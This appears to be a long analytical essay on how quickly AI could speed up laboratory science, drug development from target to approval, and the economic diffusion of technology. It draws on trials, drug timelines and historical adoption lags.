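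A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI helps people with physical laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of biology tasks over several weeks in the summer of 2025. One group could use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI could help novices misuse biology, so the trial provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained scientists.

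| Outcome | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77 people) | 6.6% (5 of 76 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Too few people finished the series for the trial to detect a moderate benefit on that measure. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that people with LLMs were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the chance of success.

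The models in the trial dated from mid-2025, when the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 was about 5%. Newer models may give much better advice, and people may have become better at asking for it. But a novice who doesn't notice that a culture is contaminated won't ask about it. Until someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, and preferably with working scientists as well, rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence of equally rapid progress in laboratory work.

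### Whether science is short of findings

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much of this record. *Could AI slow science?* (2025) gives the fuller argument for their claim in *AGI is not a milestone* that findings are not the bottleneck. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet by the measures they consider, progress stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. If more papers did not speed up progress before, they see no reason to expect papers written with AI to do so. They compare the push for more output to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the queue.

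Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the bottleneck is largely scientists' limited attention. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 90 million papers and found that in larger fields, researchers increasingly cite papers that are already famous, making it harder for new ideas to get noticed. A surge in AI-assisted papers could make this worse and add errors that take years to correct. In an earlier review, Kapoor and Narayanan found that researchers in 17 fields had accidentally let information from their test data into the data used to train their models. The mistake affected 294 papers and made the models look more accurate than they were.

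They also worry that accurate predictions could make people content with a bad theory. Astronomers who believed the Sun went round the Earth could keep improving their predictions by adding more circles to the planets' paths. With enough computing power, they might have had little reason to look for a better theory.

Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view. In 41 million scientific papers, they found that researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, while work that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. AI seems to have helped individual careers while drawing researchers toward subjects that already had plenty of data. But most of the papers predate today's agents, and ambitious researchers may be more likely both to use AI and to publish a lot.

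The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has created the kind of queue that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The computer check is finished, but the Clay Mathematics Institute expects the path to human understanding to be "arduous". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medalist, found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A commentary quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* says that producing proofs "was never the whole job", because people need to understand a result to build on it.

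The best reply is that findings differ enormously in value. Counting papers gives the discovery of CRISPR the same weight as a minor correction, so the count could rise 500-fold without many more of the discoveries that Amodei thinks drive progress. If AI produced ten times as many tools like CRISPR, laboratories could use them immediately, whereas ten times as many ordinary papers would probably clog the journals. Researchers adopt useful tools quickly, as three million did with AlphaFold.

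People can also benefit from a finding before they understand it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Mathematicians have published many results that depend on the Riemann hypothesis being true, as Hindustan Times notes. Once the proof passed its checks, those results became secure, even though nobody had understood the whole argument. AI may also ease the shortage of attention by looking for errors in papers, repeating analyses or turning 17 million lines of code into an explanation that a person can follow.

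Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about ordinary findings, and their argument is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on counts of papers or solved problems. They are less convincing about findings that people can test and use without reading a long literature, such as a new drug, though testing a drug requires a clinical trial.

### How the lag differs between fields

In mathematics, the lag between a capability and a correct result is now very short. OpenAI began training the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August 2026 and had a Lean proof by 6 September. Acceptance takes longer, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has a two-year wait. People can rely on a theorem being true within days, but they may wait years before they can use the ideas in its proof.

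Sudden advances can also happen in sciences with large collections of existing measurements, because developers can train and test a model without running new experiments. AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case. Researchers began using its predictions within a year, but Pauli's group published its discovery about fertilisation almost four years after the contest. A lag of one to five years seems reasonable for similar advances, if success means a new biological finding rather than a new treatment.

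The evidence is too thin to support a specific estimate of how much AI speeds up experimental biology. The enzyme system may be an early example of AI helping with a real discovery, but nobody outside the project can say how much time it saved. The trial by Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues suggests that a system with extensive knowledge of biology may not make a beginner much better at experiments. The trial doesn't rule out Amodei's tenfold gain, which he expects only from a much more capable system that can direct experienced people and robots. Until there is better evidence, a forecaster should estimate the gain from the number and length of the remaining experiments rather than from the rate of progress in mathematics.

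The lag is hardest to estimate where experts have to judge whether a result is interesting, as they did in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. AI's skill at running studies may improve faster than its judgement, which is harder to train. People would then spend more time choosing questions and rejecting weak answers, and a laboratory with unlimited AI help could still produce only as many good studies as its senior researchers had time to assess.

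## Timing a new treatment from molecule to patient

A biologist can use an AlphaFold prediction the day it comes out, but patients wait much longer for a new drug. CNA's *Big Pharma, with eye on Anthropic, says AI is shrinking drug discovery* reports that bringing a drug to market takes 10 to 15 years and that nearly nine in ten drugs fail in human trials. AI could make each attempt faster, so that working drugs arrive sooner. It could also make each attempt more likely to succeed, so that companies lose fewer years to failures.

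### From a target to the first volunteer

A project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers hope to alter in order to treat a disease. Finding one has no typical duration. Biologists learned in 1982 that mutated RAS genes can drive human cancers, but the FDA did not approve a drug that attaches to a RAS protein until 2021. AI can search genetic data and published papers for possible targets quickly, and Novartis told Reuters that its AI tools had helped find five for kidney disease. But nobody knows whether a target matters until patients have taken a drug that acts on it.

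Chemists then look for a molecule that alters the target and does little else. Steven Paul and colleagues, most of them at Eli Lilly, estimated in 2010 that this takes about 4.5 years. They allowed one year to find molecules that attach to the target, 1.5 years to pick out the promising ones and two years to improve them. They put the success rates of these steps at 80%, 75% and 85%, which means about half of all projects complete all three.

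Most of that time is spent on repeated cycles of designing, making and testing molecules, and drug companies report that this work now takes much less time. Novo Nordisk says AI has cut the number of cycles from about eight to three and the length of each from eight weeks to four, CNA reports. That would reduce 64 weeks of work to 12. Novartis says the average time from the start of a project to a drug candidate has fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. These are the companies' own figures, and not every company has had such success. Rawat reports in *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases* that Vertex had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds, and that none produced a working drug, according to Vertex's executive chairman.

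Animal tests take about another year, and Paul and colleagues estimated that 69% of candidates pass. Researchers give animals higher doses than people would take and examine their organs for damage. For a drug that people will take for years, regulators normally expect a six-month study in rodents and a nine-month study in another species, although companies can run these during the early human trials. AI can predict some kinds of harm before anyone makes the molecule, but it could save the time these studies take only if regulators accepted a substitute for them. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and human tissue, starting with antibody drugs.

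### Three phases of human trials

The best-documented success rates come from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), an American trade group, which worked with two research firms to follow 9,704 drug programmes between 2011 and 2020.

In phase 1, doctors give the drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. They start low and watch each group before raising the dose for the next. The FDA's guide for patients, quoted in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, says the phase takes several months. BIO's average is longer, at 2.3 years, because it also includes the time companies spend analysing results, raising money and planning the next trial. About 52% of drugs move on to phase 2.

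Phase 2, which enrolls up to several hundred patients, is usually the first real test of whether a drug works. It takes 3.6 years on average, and only 28.9% of drugs pass. If AI is choosing better targets, more drugs should pass this phase.

Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. It takes 3.3 years on average. Hospitals have to find suitable patients who agree to take part, then follow each one long enough to see a difference. BIO found that 57.8% of drugs pass. The FDA's guide gives 25% to 30%, but the basis for that range is less clearly documented than BIO's count.

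AI can help companies choose hospitals, find eligible patients and draft documents, and it can occasionally make a whole study unnecessary. Sanofi told Reuters that it had saved at least a year on an asthma drug, lunsekimig, because an AI-based analysis let it skip a dose-selection study. But once a trial has started, AI can't shorten the time a patient's disease takes to progress.

### Review, manufacture and first use

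After phase 3, the company sends its results to the regulator. The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within about 12 months of receiving the application, or eight months under priority review. Its staff check the data and may inspect the factories and hospitals involved. In BIO's count, this stage took 1.3 years on average, and 90.6% of drugs passed. A drug that enters phase 1 therefore has about an 8% chance of approval (0.52 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079).

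Companies usually prepare for manufacturing during the trials, so it adds little time if nothing goes wrong. They have to show that every batch is the same and that the drug stays stable in storage. Regulators normally want 12 months of data on stored samples, though storing samples at a higher temperature gives an earlier indication of how long the drug will last. Some treatments are much harder to make in quantity. For most CAR-T therapies, technicians have to alter each patient's own immune cells, which takes weeks.

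Even after approval, patients may have to wait for insurers and doctors to accept the drug.

### Adding up two timelines for one drug

The table covers a pill for a lung disease that doctors have to track for a year. The pass rates and today's durations come from Paul and colleagues for the first two stages and from BIO for the trials and review. The last row and the favourable column are illustrative. The favourable case assumes that AI designs the molecule, the drug works well, hospitals recruit quickly and each stage starts as soon as the one before it ends.

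| Stage | Share that pass | Today (years) | Favourable (years) | What limits the favourable case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the molecule | 51% | 4.5 | 1.0 | Making and testing real molecules |
| Animal tests | 69% | 1.0 | 0.5 | Waiting for any damage to appear |
| Phase 1 | 52% | 2.3 | 0.5 | Watching each dose before raising it |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 3.6 | 1.0 | Recruiting patients and treating them for about six months |
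| Phase 3 | 58% | 3.3 | 1.75 | Six months to recruit, 12 to treat and three to analyse |
| Review | 91% | 1.3 | 0.25 | Checking data and factories |
| First routine use | Not measured | 0.5 | 0.25 | Supply and payment |

Today: 4.5 + 1.0 + 2.3 + 3.6 + 3.3 + 1.3 + 0.5 = 16.5 years

Favourable: 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 1.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 5.25 years

The favourable path is about three times as fast. Of the 11.25 years saved, faster design accounts for 3.5 and shorter human trials for almost six. If AI sped up only the design, the drug would still take 13 years, or 12 if the molecule were designed instantly. Most of the other savings require companies to fund trials without pausing, hospitals to recruit faster and regulators to answer sooner.

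Both timelines describe a drug that succeeds. On the favourable schedule, a drug that fails at the end of phase 2 takes three years to do so. If a company tried three drugs one after another and only the third worked, patients would wait 11.25 years (3 + 3 + 5.25), compared with 5.25 years if it tested all three at once. A forecaster who expects a cure soon after powerful AI arrives therefore has to assume either that the first attempts will succeed or that someone will pay for many attempts at once.

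### How AI-designed drugs have done

No AI-designed drug had won FDA approval by late November 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 new drugs up to 9 October, and neither of the two leading AI candidates is among them. AIAIAI.FYI counted none on 18 November. An anonymous website, *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, reported none approved in the United States or the European Union a week later. AI may have helped with some step in developing drugs on the list, but that is a much looser standard than designing them.

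Rentosertib has the clearest claim to the label. Insilico Medicine, the company that developed it, used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Getting from the identification of the target to preclinical studies took 18 months, according to Mondaq's *Can Generative AI Help Us Live Longer?*

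Insilico tested it on 71 patients in China in a phase 2a trial (a small, early phase 2 trial), which *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes. Researchers randomly assigned the patients to four groups of roughly equal size, which took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly checked safety, and the side effects included liver problems and diarrhoea.

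The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that it rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. This is promising because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 people, and the 95% confidence intervals were wide, from 11 to 186 mL for the 60 mg group and from −116 to 76 mL for the placebo group. The intervals overlap, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the measured difference.

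The phase 3 trial of rentosertib will enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). It will run at 47 centres in China and measure the yearly decline in forced vital capacity (Excélsior, *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*). Doctors gave the first dose on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if things go well, which would mean late 2029 or 2030 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, so the quick design stage would make up only about a seventh of the total time.

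AI did not shorten the phase 3 trial. Wuyts, Kolb and colleagues (2016) report in *First Data on Efficacy and Safety of Nintedanib* that nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, also had 52-week phase 3 trials that measured the decline in forced vital capacity. The disease progresses slowly, so researchers need about a year to see whether a drug has changed its course, regardless of how the drug was designed.

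Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is closer to approval. In phase 3, 52% to 61% of patients had at least a 90% improvement on a standard score of severity, and about 25% to 33% had completely clear skin, according to AJMC (2026). In a separate trial, more than 2.5 times as many patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks on zasocitinib as on deucravacitinib, an approved drug with the same target, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Zasocitinib Shows Superior Skin Clearance In Phase 3 Psoriasis Trial* (2026).

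These results are much stronger than rentosertib's, but it's less clear that zasocitinib was designed by AI. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, which calculates how molecules attract and repel each other. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* dates that work to around 2016 and notes that the target, a protein called TYK2, was already known. If zasocitinib counts, the first AI-designed drug will have taken about 11 years. Otherwise, the first approval is probably several years away.

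Takeda, which now owns zasocitinib, says the FDA has accepted its application under priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. According to AJMC (2025), the company had announced the first phase 3 results by December 2025 and planned at that time to start filing in its 2026 financial year. So even with a faster review, the decision will come more than a year after good results.

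Other candidates have done worse. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that an AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial. Isomorphic Labs has raised at least $7.7 billion but still has no drug in human trials, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*.

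AI-designed drugs seem to do better than average in early trials. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported that 21 of 24 (88%) had passed phase 1, compared with BIO's figure of 52% for all drugs. In phase 2, 4 of 10 had passed, but with so few drugs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer phase 2 rate of 45% for companies built around AI, against 29% for the industry, but warns that the data are limited.

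If the pass rates of 88% and 45% hold up and later stages stay the same, a drug entering phase 1 would have about a 21% chance of approval instead of 8%. If a company tested ten such drugs, the chance that at least one would be approved would rise from 56% to about 90%. This assumes that the drugs succeed or fail independently, but ten drugs with the same mistaken target would probably all fail.

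AI may not explain the whole difference. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and companies may have used AI on well-understood targets whose drugs were already likely to be safe. A McKinsey consultant cited by Rawat says that around a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages come from unintended effects elsewhere in the body, which current AI models struggle to predict.

The number of candidates is growing slowly. Researchers counted 129 in human trials in March 2026, up from about 117 eight months earlier, CNA reports. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor who worked on the count, expects a sharp rise over the next three years. He doesn't expect regulators to approve these drugs any faster, because human trials will still hold them up.

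### Whether trials are slow because most drugs barely work

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy delays clinical trials but attributes much of their slowness to weak drugs. If a cancer drug adds only a few months of life and has serious side effects, researchers need a huge study to tell whether it helps. He expects AI to design drugs so effective that small, quick trials will be enough.

The statistics support him on the size of trials. Let h be the death rate with the new drug divided by the death rate without it. A trial with two equal groups has a 90% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, once this many patients have died:

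deaths needed ≈ 42 / (ln h)²

The trial must record about 840 deaths if the drug cuts the death rate by a fifth (h = 0.8), but only about 87 if the drug halves it (h = 0.5).

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators authorised in nine months. He says two months would arguably have been enough. He estimates that a very effective drug would take about a year from start to finish, and says that a few such attempts, with many drugs in development at once, would fit comfortably into his 5-to-10-year timeline.

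The Covid-19 vaccines worked very well. In Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial of about 43,000 people, 162 of the 170 who fell ill had received the placebo. The trial recorded those 170 cases in less than four months because the virus was spreading fast. Governments had also ordered doses in advance, which let companies build factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. An equally effective drug against a slow disease would take longer to test and would not have advance orders.

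In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo, who co-founded a project to make clinical trials easier to run, was responding to an interview in which he again suggested that trials might take one year. She argues that even an excellent drug has to wait while hospitals recruit patients, couriers deliver refrigerated vials and regulators explain what they want.

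Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Tests in rats whose ovaries have been removed predict unusually well whether a drug will work, and 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs pass phase 3, compared with 57.8% of all drugs. Yet the phase 3 trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

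The trials are so large because fractures are rare. Suppose 1% of untreated people break a bone each year and a new drug halves that rate. By the formula above, which works for fractures as well as deaths, the trial needs about 87 fractures. With 2,000 people split equally between the drug and a placebo, about 15 would have a fracture each year, so the trial would last almost six years. With 10,000 people it would last about 14 months. A real trial may also have to compare the new drug with an effective older one. The difference would then be smaller, and the trial would need many more fractures.

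Companies can finish trials faster by recruiting more participants, but only up to a point, because recruitment takes time and money and some drugs take years to have any effect.

Safety testing sets another minimum, no matter how well the drug works. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, about 3,000 people have to take the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Regulators may accept that uncertainty in a drug for a deadly cancer, but they are less likely to accept it in a preventive pill for millions of healthy people.

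Teslo also points out that trials produce knowledge. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on animals and on cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to human biology. To predict reliably what a drug will do in people, they need human data from trials, so they can improve only as fast as trials supply results. Teslo concludes that countries should run many more small, early trials. In Australia most of these can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. People in the industry told her that Australian sites begin giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones.

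Amodei could reply that better laboratory models would reduce the testing needed in people. Sanofi's skipped study is a small example. But a regulator would want evidence that such a model predicts what happens in patients, which means comparing its predictions with trial results.

The Works in Progress podcast *Will AI solve medicine?*, by Jacob Trefethen and Saloni Dattani, covers other obstacles in separate parts on animal models, efficacy, safety, manufacturing, research funding and trust. More effective drugs would help with some of these more than others. A company with an excellent candidate could still lack the money for a phase 3 trial or be unable to make enough of the drug.

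On balance, Amodei is right that very effective drugs can get through trials much faster than average, but as Teslo points out, this does not bring every trial down to a year. Amodei's estimate is most plausible for diseases in which patients die or recover quickly, and least plausible for those in which the harm is rare or develops slowly.

### What a fast approval saves

Daraxonrasib, a pill for pancreatic cancer, had the kind of success Amodei has in mind. It blocks the mutated RAS proteins that drive most pancreatic tumours, which drugmakers had failed to do for decades, according to Michigan Public's *FDA approves landmark pancreatic cancer drug that's shown to improve survival* (2026). In a trial of 500 patients whose cancer had spread despite earlier treatment, median survival was 13.2 months with the drug and 6.7 months with standard chemotherapy, the FDA reports.

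The FDA approved the drug on 26 August 2026, 35 days after accepting the application, which CancerNetwork (2026) dates to 22 July. The agency used a pilot programme that offers very quick reviews of drugs it considers national priorities. According to the FDA, the company had said on 13 April that it intended to apply. The 100 days from that statement to the application's acceptance were almost three times as long as the review.

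The FDA approved the drug 6.5 months before its deadline. Revolution Medicines, the drug's maker, had worked on this way of blocking RAS since 2014, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Approves Daraxonrasib, Validating RAS(ON) Tri-Complex Platform in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026). Even this exceptionally fast review saved only about 4% of the total time.

The human trials were also quick. Patients first took daraxonrasib in 2022, and it was approved about four years later, compared with BIO's average of 10.5 years. The drug's large effect helped, and researchers could measure survival quickly because most patients on chemotherapy died within seven months. Four years is close to the favourable timeline for a different disease, and the company achieved it without relying on powerful AI, but it is still about four times as long as Amodei's year.

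Policy can shorten other stages too. In this case the FDA took two days to let doctors request the drug for some patients before approval. Regulators could also make it easier to start early trials, as Australia does. But they still have to wait for trial results, and a fast review doesn't help a drug with weak ones. In November the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug, because its phase 3 trial had not shown that patients lived longer. BioSpace, which reports the rejection, adds that the FDA's quick-review programme may be winding down, so future drugs may not get a decision in 35 days.

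An approved drug may also be too expensive for many patients. Michigan Public reports that a month's supply of daraxonrasib costs about $39,800, which comes to almost $480,000 a year.

### Why some diseases take longer to test

A trial has to last long enough for patients to improve or get worse, and that time varies enormously between diseases.

| Condition | Typical result that researchers measure | Time each patient is followed |
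|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection | Whether the bacteria and symptoms have gone | A few weeks |
| Psoriasis | How much skin has cleared | 16 weeks for the main result |
| Pulmonary fibrosis | Decline in forced vital capacity | 52 weeks |
| Osteoporosis | Broken bones | 3 to 5 years |
| Dementia prevention | Decline in memory and thinking | Often more than 4 years |
| Ageing | Death or lasting good health | Decades |

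Preventing dementia is especially slow because researchers have to start with people who are still well. An American-led trial called A4 gave the antibody solanezumab or a placebo to 1,169 older people who had amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, but no symptoms. Recruitment began in 2014, treatment lasted about four and a half years, and results reported in 2023 showed that the drug had not slowed their decline. Even if the drug had worked, it would have taken much of those nine years to show it.

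Researchers can sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts whether patients will benefit. For example, lower blood pressure predicts fewer strokes, so a company can test a new blood pressure drug without waiting for strokes. Surrogates also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found the FDA used quick surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7% to 23%. The cancers differ in other ways, so trial length may explain only part of the funding gap.

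A misleading surrogate can be dangerous. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs such as flecainide to people with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death. The drugs made the heartbeats more regular, but in a later large trial, more than twice as many people died on the drugs as on the placebo.

Showing that a surrogate is reliable therefore requires separate evidence. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted as a surrogate for fractures, even though much of the evidence already existed. Drug companies held the data from different trials, nobody had a strong incentive to pay for combining them, and the approval process was long and unclear. AI could have analysed the combined data quickly, but it would not have made the companies share them.

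In August 2026 the FDA cleared a blood test for pTau217, a protein that indicates whether a person is likely to have amyloid in the brain, according to Drug Discovery News' *FDA approves first RAS-targeting drug for pancreatic cancer*. The test could make it much cheaper to find people for Alzheimer's prevention trials. But a drug that improved the test result would not necessarily protect memory. In 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab because it removed amyloid, although its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it helped patients. Its maker abandoned it in 2024.

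Treatments for ageing are even harder to time. In 2026 Insilico reported that rentosertib had lowered patients' predicted biological age on six "clocks", formulas that estimate age from proteins in the body. According to Mondaq, the study couldn't fully separate an effect on ageing from an effect on the patients' lung disease. The Nobel laureate Michael Levitt said he wanted to see the experiment in healthy volunteers. Such a trial would be hard to arrange because regulators don't treat ageing as a disease that a drug can be approved for.

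Amodei recognises the problem and suggests that researchers may most need reliable markers of ageing, ones that improve only if a person's ageing has slowed. It is hard to prove that a marker has this property. AI could look for candidates in stored blood samples from people whose later health is known, but that would show only that the marker predicts ageing. To show that changing the marker also changes how long people live, researchers would have to treat people and wait, or persuade regulators that results in shorter-lived animals were good enough.

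The choice of endpoint can affect the timeline more than all the time AI saves in design. The favourable timeline would grow from 5.25 years to 8.75 for a drug that needed 4.5 years of treatment in phase 3, and to 24.25 for a drug against ageing that needed 20 years of follow-up. If regulators accepted a marker that showed a result within a year, either drug could return to the 5.25-year schedule.

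## Timing the spread of a working technology

A patient can take an approved drug without changing much else, but a firm that buys a new technology may have to move its machines, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it gains much. A product can therefore work well for decades before it noticeably changes an economy, and the electric motor is the classic example.

### Factories built around a shaft

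In 1900 steam still provided around 80% of the power for driving machinery in American factories, according to Devine (1983), although electric motors had first driven factory machines about 16 years earlier. A typical factory had one steam engine, which turned a shaft under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners built factories several storeys high to keep the shafts short. They put machines where the shaft could drive them, even if workers then had to carry half-finished goods back and forth.

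In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In an earlier version (1989), he wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos, the machines that generate electricity, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts. Later they divided the machines into groups, each with a shorter shaft and a smaller motor. Finally they gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing*, which describes these stages, finds that motors saved only a little energy and that the larger gain came from reorganising the factory.

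Without overhead shafts, owners could put up light, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and alter one department without stopping the whole plant. But a steam-driven factory that still worked was rarely worth scrapping, and David and Wright (1999) attribute much of the delay to this in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Power from the regional utilities also remained expensive until after 1914–17. In the 1920s investment boomed and owners built new plants designed for electricity. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

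Between 1919 and 1929, US manufacturing output grew by more than 5% a year relative to the labour and capital that went into it, compared with less than 1% a year over about the previous three decades. Electricity was only part of the reason. The United States had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50% to 70% faster than prices over a decade, so owners had more to gain from using labour well.

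The roughly 40 years between the first factory motors and the surge therefore depended on power prices, wages and the age of the old buildings as well as on the motor, so a forecaster can't just add 40 years to the date of ChatGPT. But the mechanism may still apply. Suppose an insurer uses AI to read a claim in one minute instead of an hour, but the file then waits two days for a supervisor's approval. Customers will notice little until the insurer decides which claims can skip the supervisor and who is responsible for wrong payments.

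### Why measured gains come later still

Official statistics can understate progress while firms reorganise. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that technologies like AI need large investments, such as training and new procedures, that national accounts measure poorly.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the work instead, and annual output falls to 90. Statisticians see productivity fall by 10%, although the ten are creating something valuable. When they return to production, the new procedures let the firm make 120 units a year. Statisticians then see productivity rise by a third, but don't count the 20 units the firm gave up to achieve it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

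Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% higher than the official figure if the national accounts had included the intangible investment that went with computers and software. Firms had been using computers for decades by then, so this kind of measurement error can last a long time.

Because of the J-curve, weak productivity figures are poor evidence that AI is failing, but they don't show that a boom is coming either. A firm that spent two years training its staff to use a useless product would see the same dip in output without the later rise. To tell the two cases apart, economists need to know whether firms that have finished reorganising are doing better than the rest.

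### How long technologies take to reach a country

Economists have also measured the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and the date a country starts to use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries and reports an average lag of 45 years. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) extends the work to 31 technologies, including mobile networks and solar power, and reports an average of 41 years. The table gives some of their results.

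| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Newer technologies have generally arrived sooner. Fink and colleagues fit this trend with an equation:

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

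For a technology invented in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the equation gives a lag of about eight years. A separate equation for technologies invented after 1990 gives about a year and a half, but those technologies are all mobile networks. The estimates are also rough, since 43% of the original estimates were too implausible or imprecise to use.

These lags measure when a technology arrives, which can be decades before it changes the economy. American factories had electric motors within a few years of 1882, but the surge in productivity came in the 1920s. Comin and Mestieri Ferrer (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate the date a technology arrives in a country from how heavily the country uses it afterwards. Over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies but fell further behind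 in how heavily they used them. Steamships and motor ships came to Indonesia 131 years later than to Britain, while computers came to Vietnam only 11 years later than to the United States. But the gap in use between Vietnam and the United States for computers was wider than the gap between Indonesia and Britain for ships.

AI reached most countries almost at once, and anyone there with a phone and a connection can open a chatbot. It is still uncertain how long people and firms will take to use it heavily and change their work around it, and the historical record is less encouraging. In Comin and Mestieri Ferrer's model of the Industrial Revolution, even the rich economies took about a century to reach their modern productivity growth rate of 2% a year.

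### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, stage by stage

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents their full case for a slow transformation. It uses "invention" for new AI methods and "innovation" for products that people can use. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion follows as more people and firms adopt it and adapt to it.

A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies these terms to law. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use it widely is diffusion. Each step can be slow for its own reasons.

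Developers may need to see a model fail in real use before they can improve it. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra describes how this could slow AI down. Developers of a self-driving car have to wait for it to encounter unusual situations on real roads, and many people won't want it tested on them while it still makes mistakes.

A product also has to be reliable enough for the job. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT. A tool that is right nine times out of ten may save a lawyer little time, because the lawyer still has to check every citation.

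Customers are especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a program that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and found that it missed two-thirds of the cases at their hospital. Such a result gives a hospital good reason to test the next program for months before relying on it.

Changing the organisation may take longest. If a law firm charges by the hour and AI cuts a day of research to an hour, the firm loses most of its fee for that work. To benefit, it has to charge differently, find other work for its junior lawyers and train them without the research they used to learn from. The partners may disagree about these changes, and improving the model won't resolve that.

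Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to pass through these stages because earlier general-purpose technologies did. They also note in *AGI is not a milestone* that growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3% a year. This growth was remarkable because it lasted so long.

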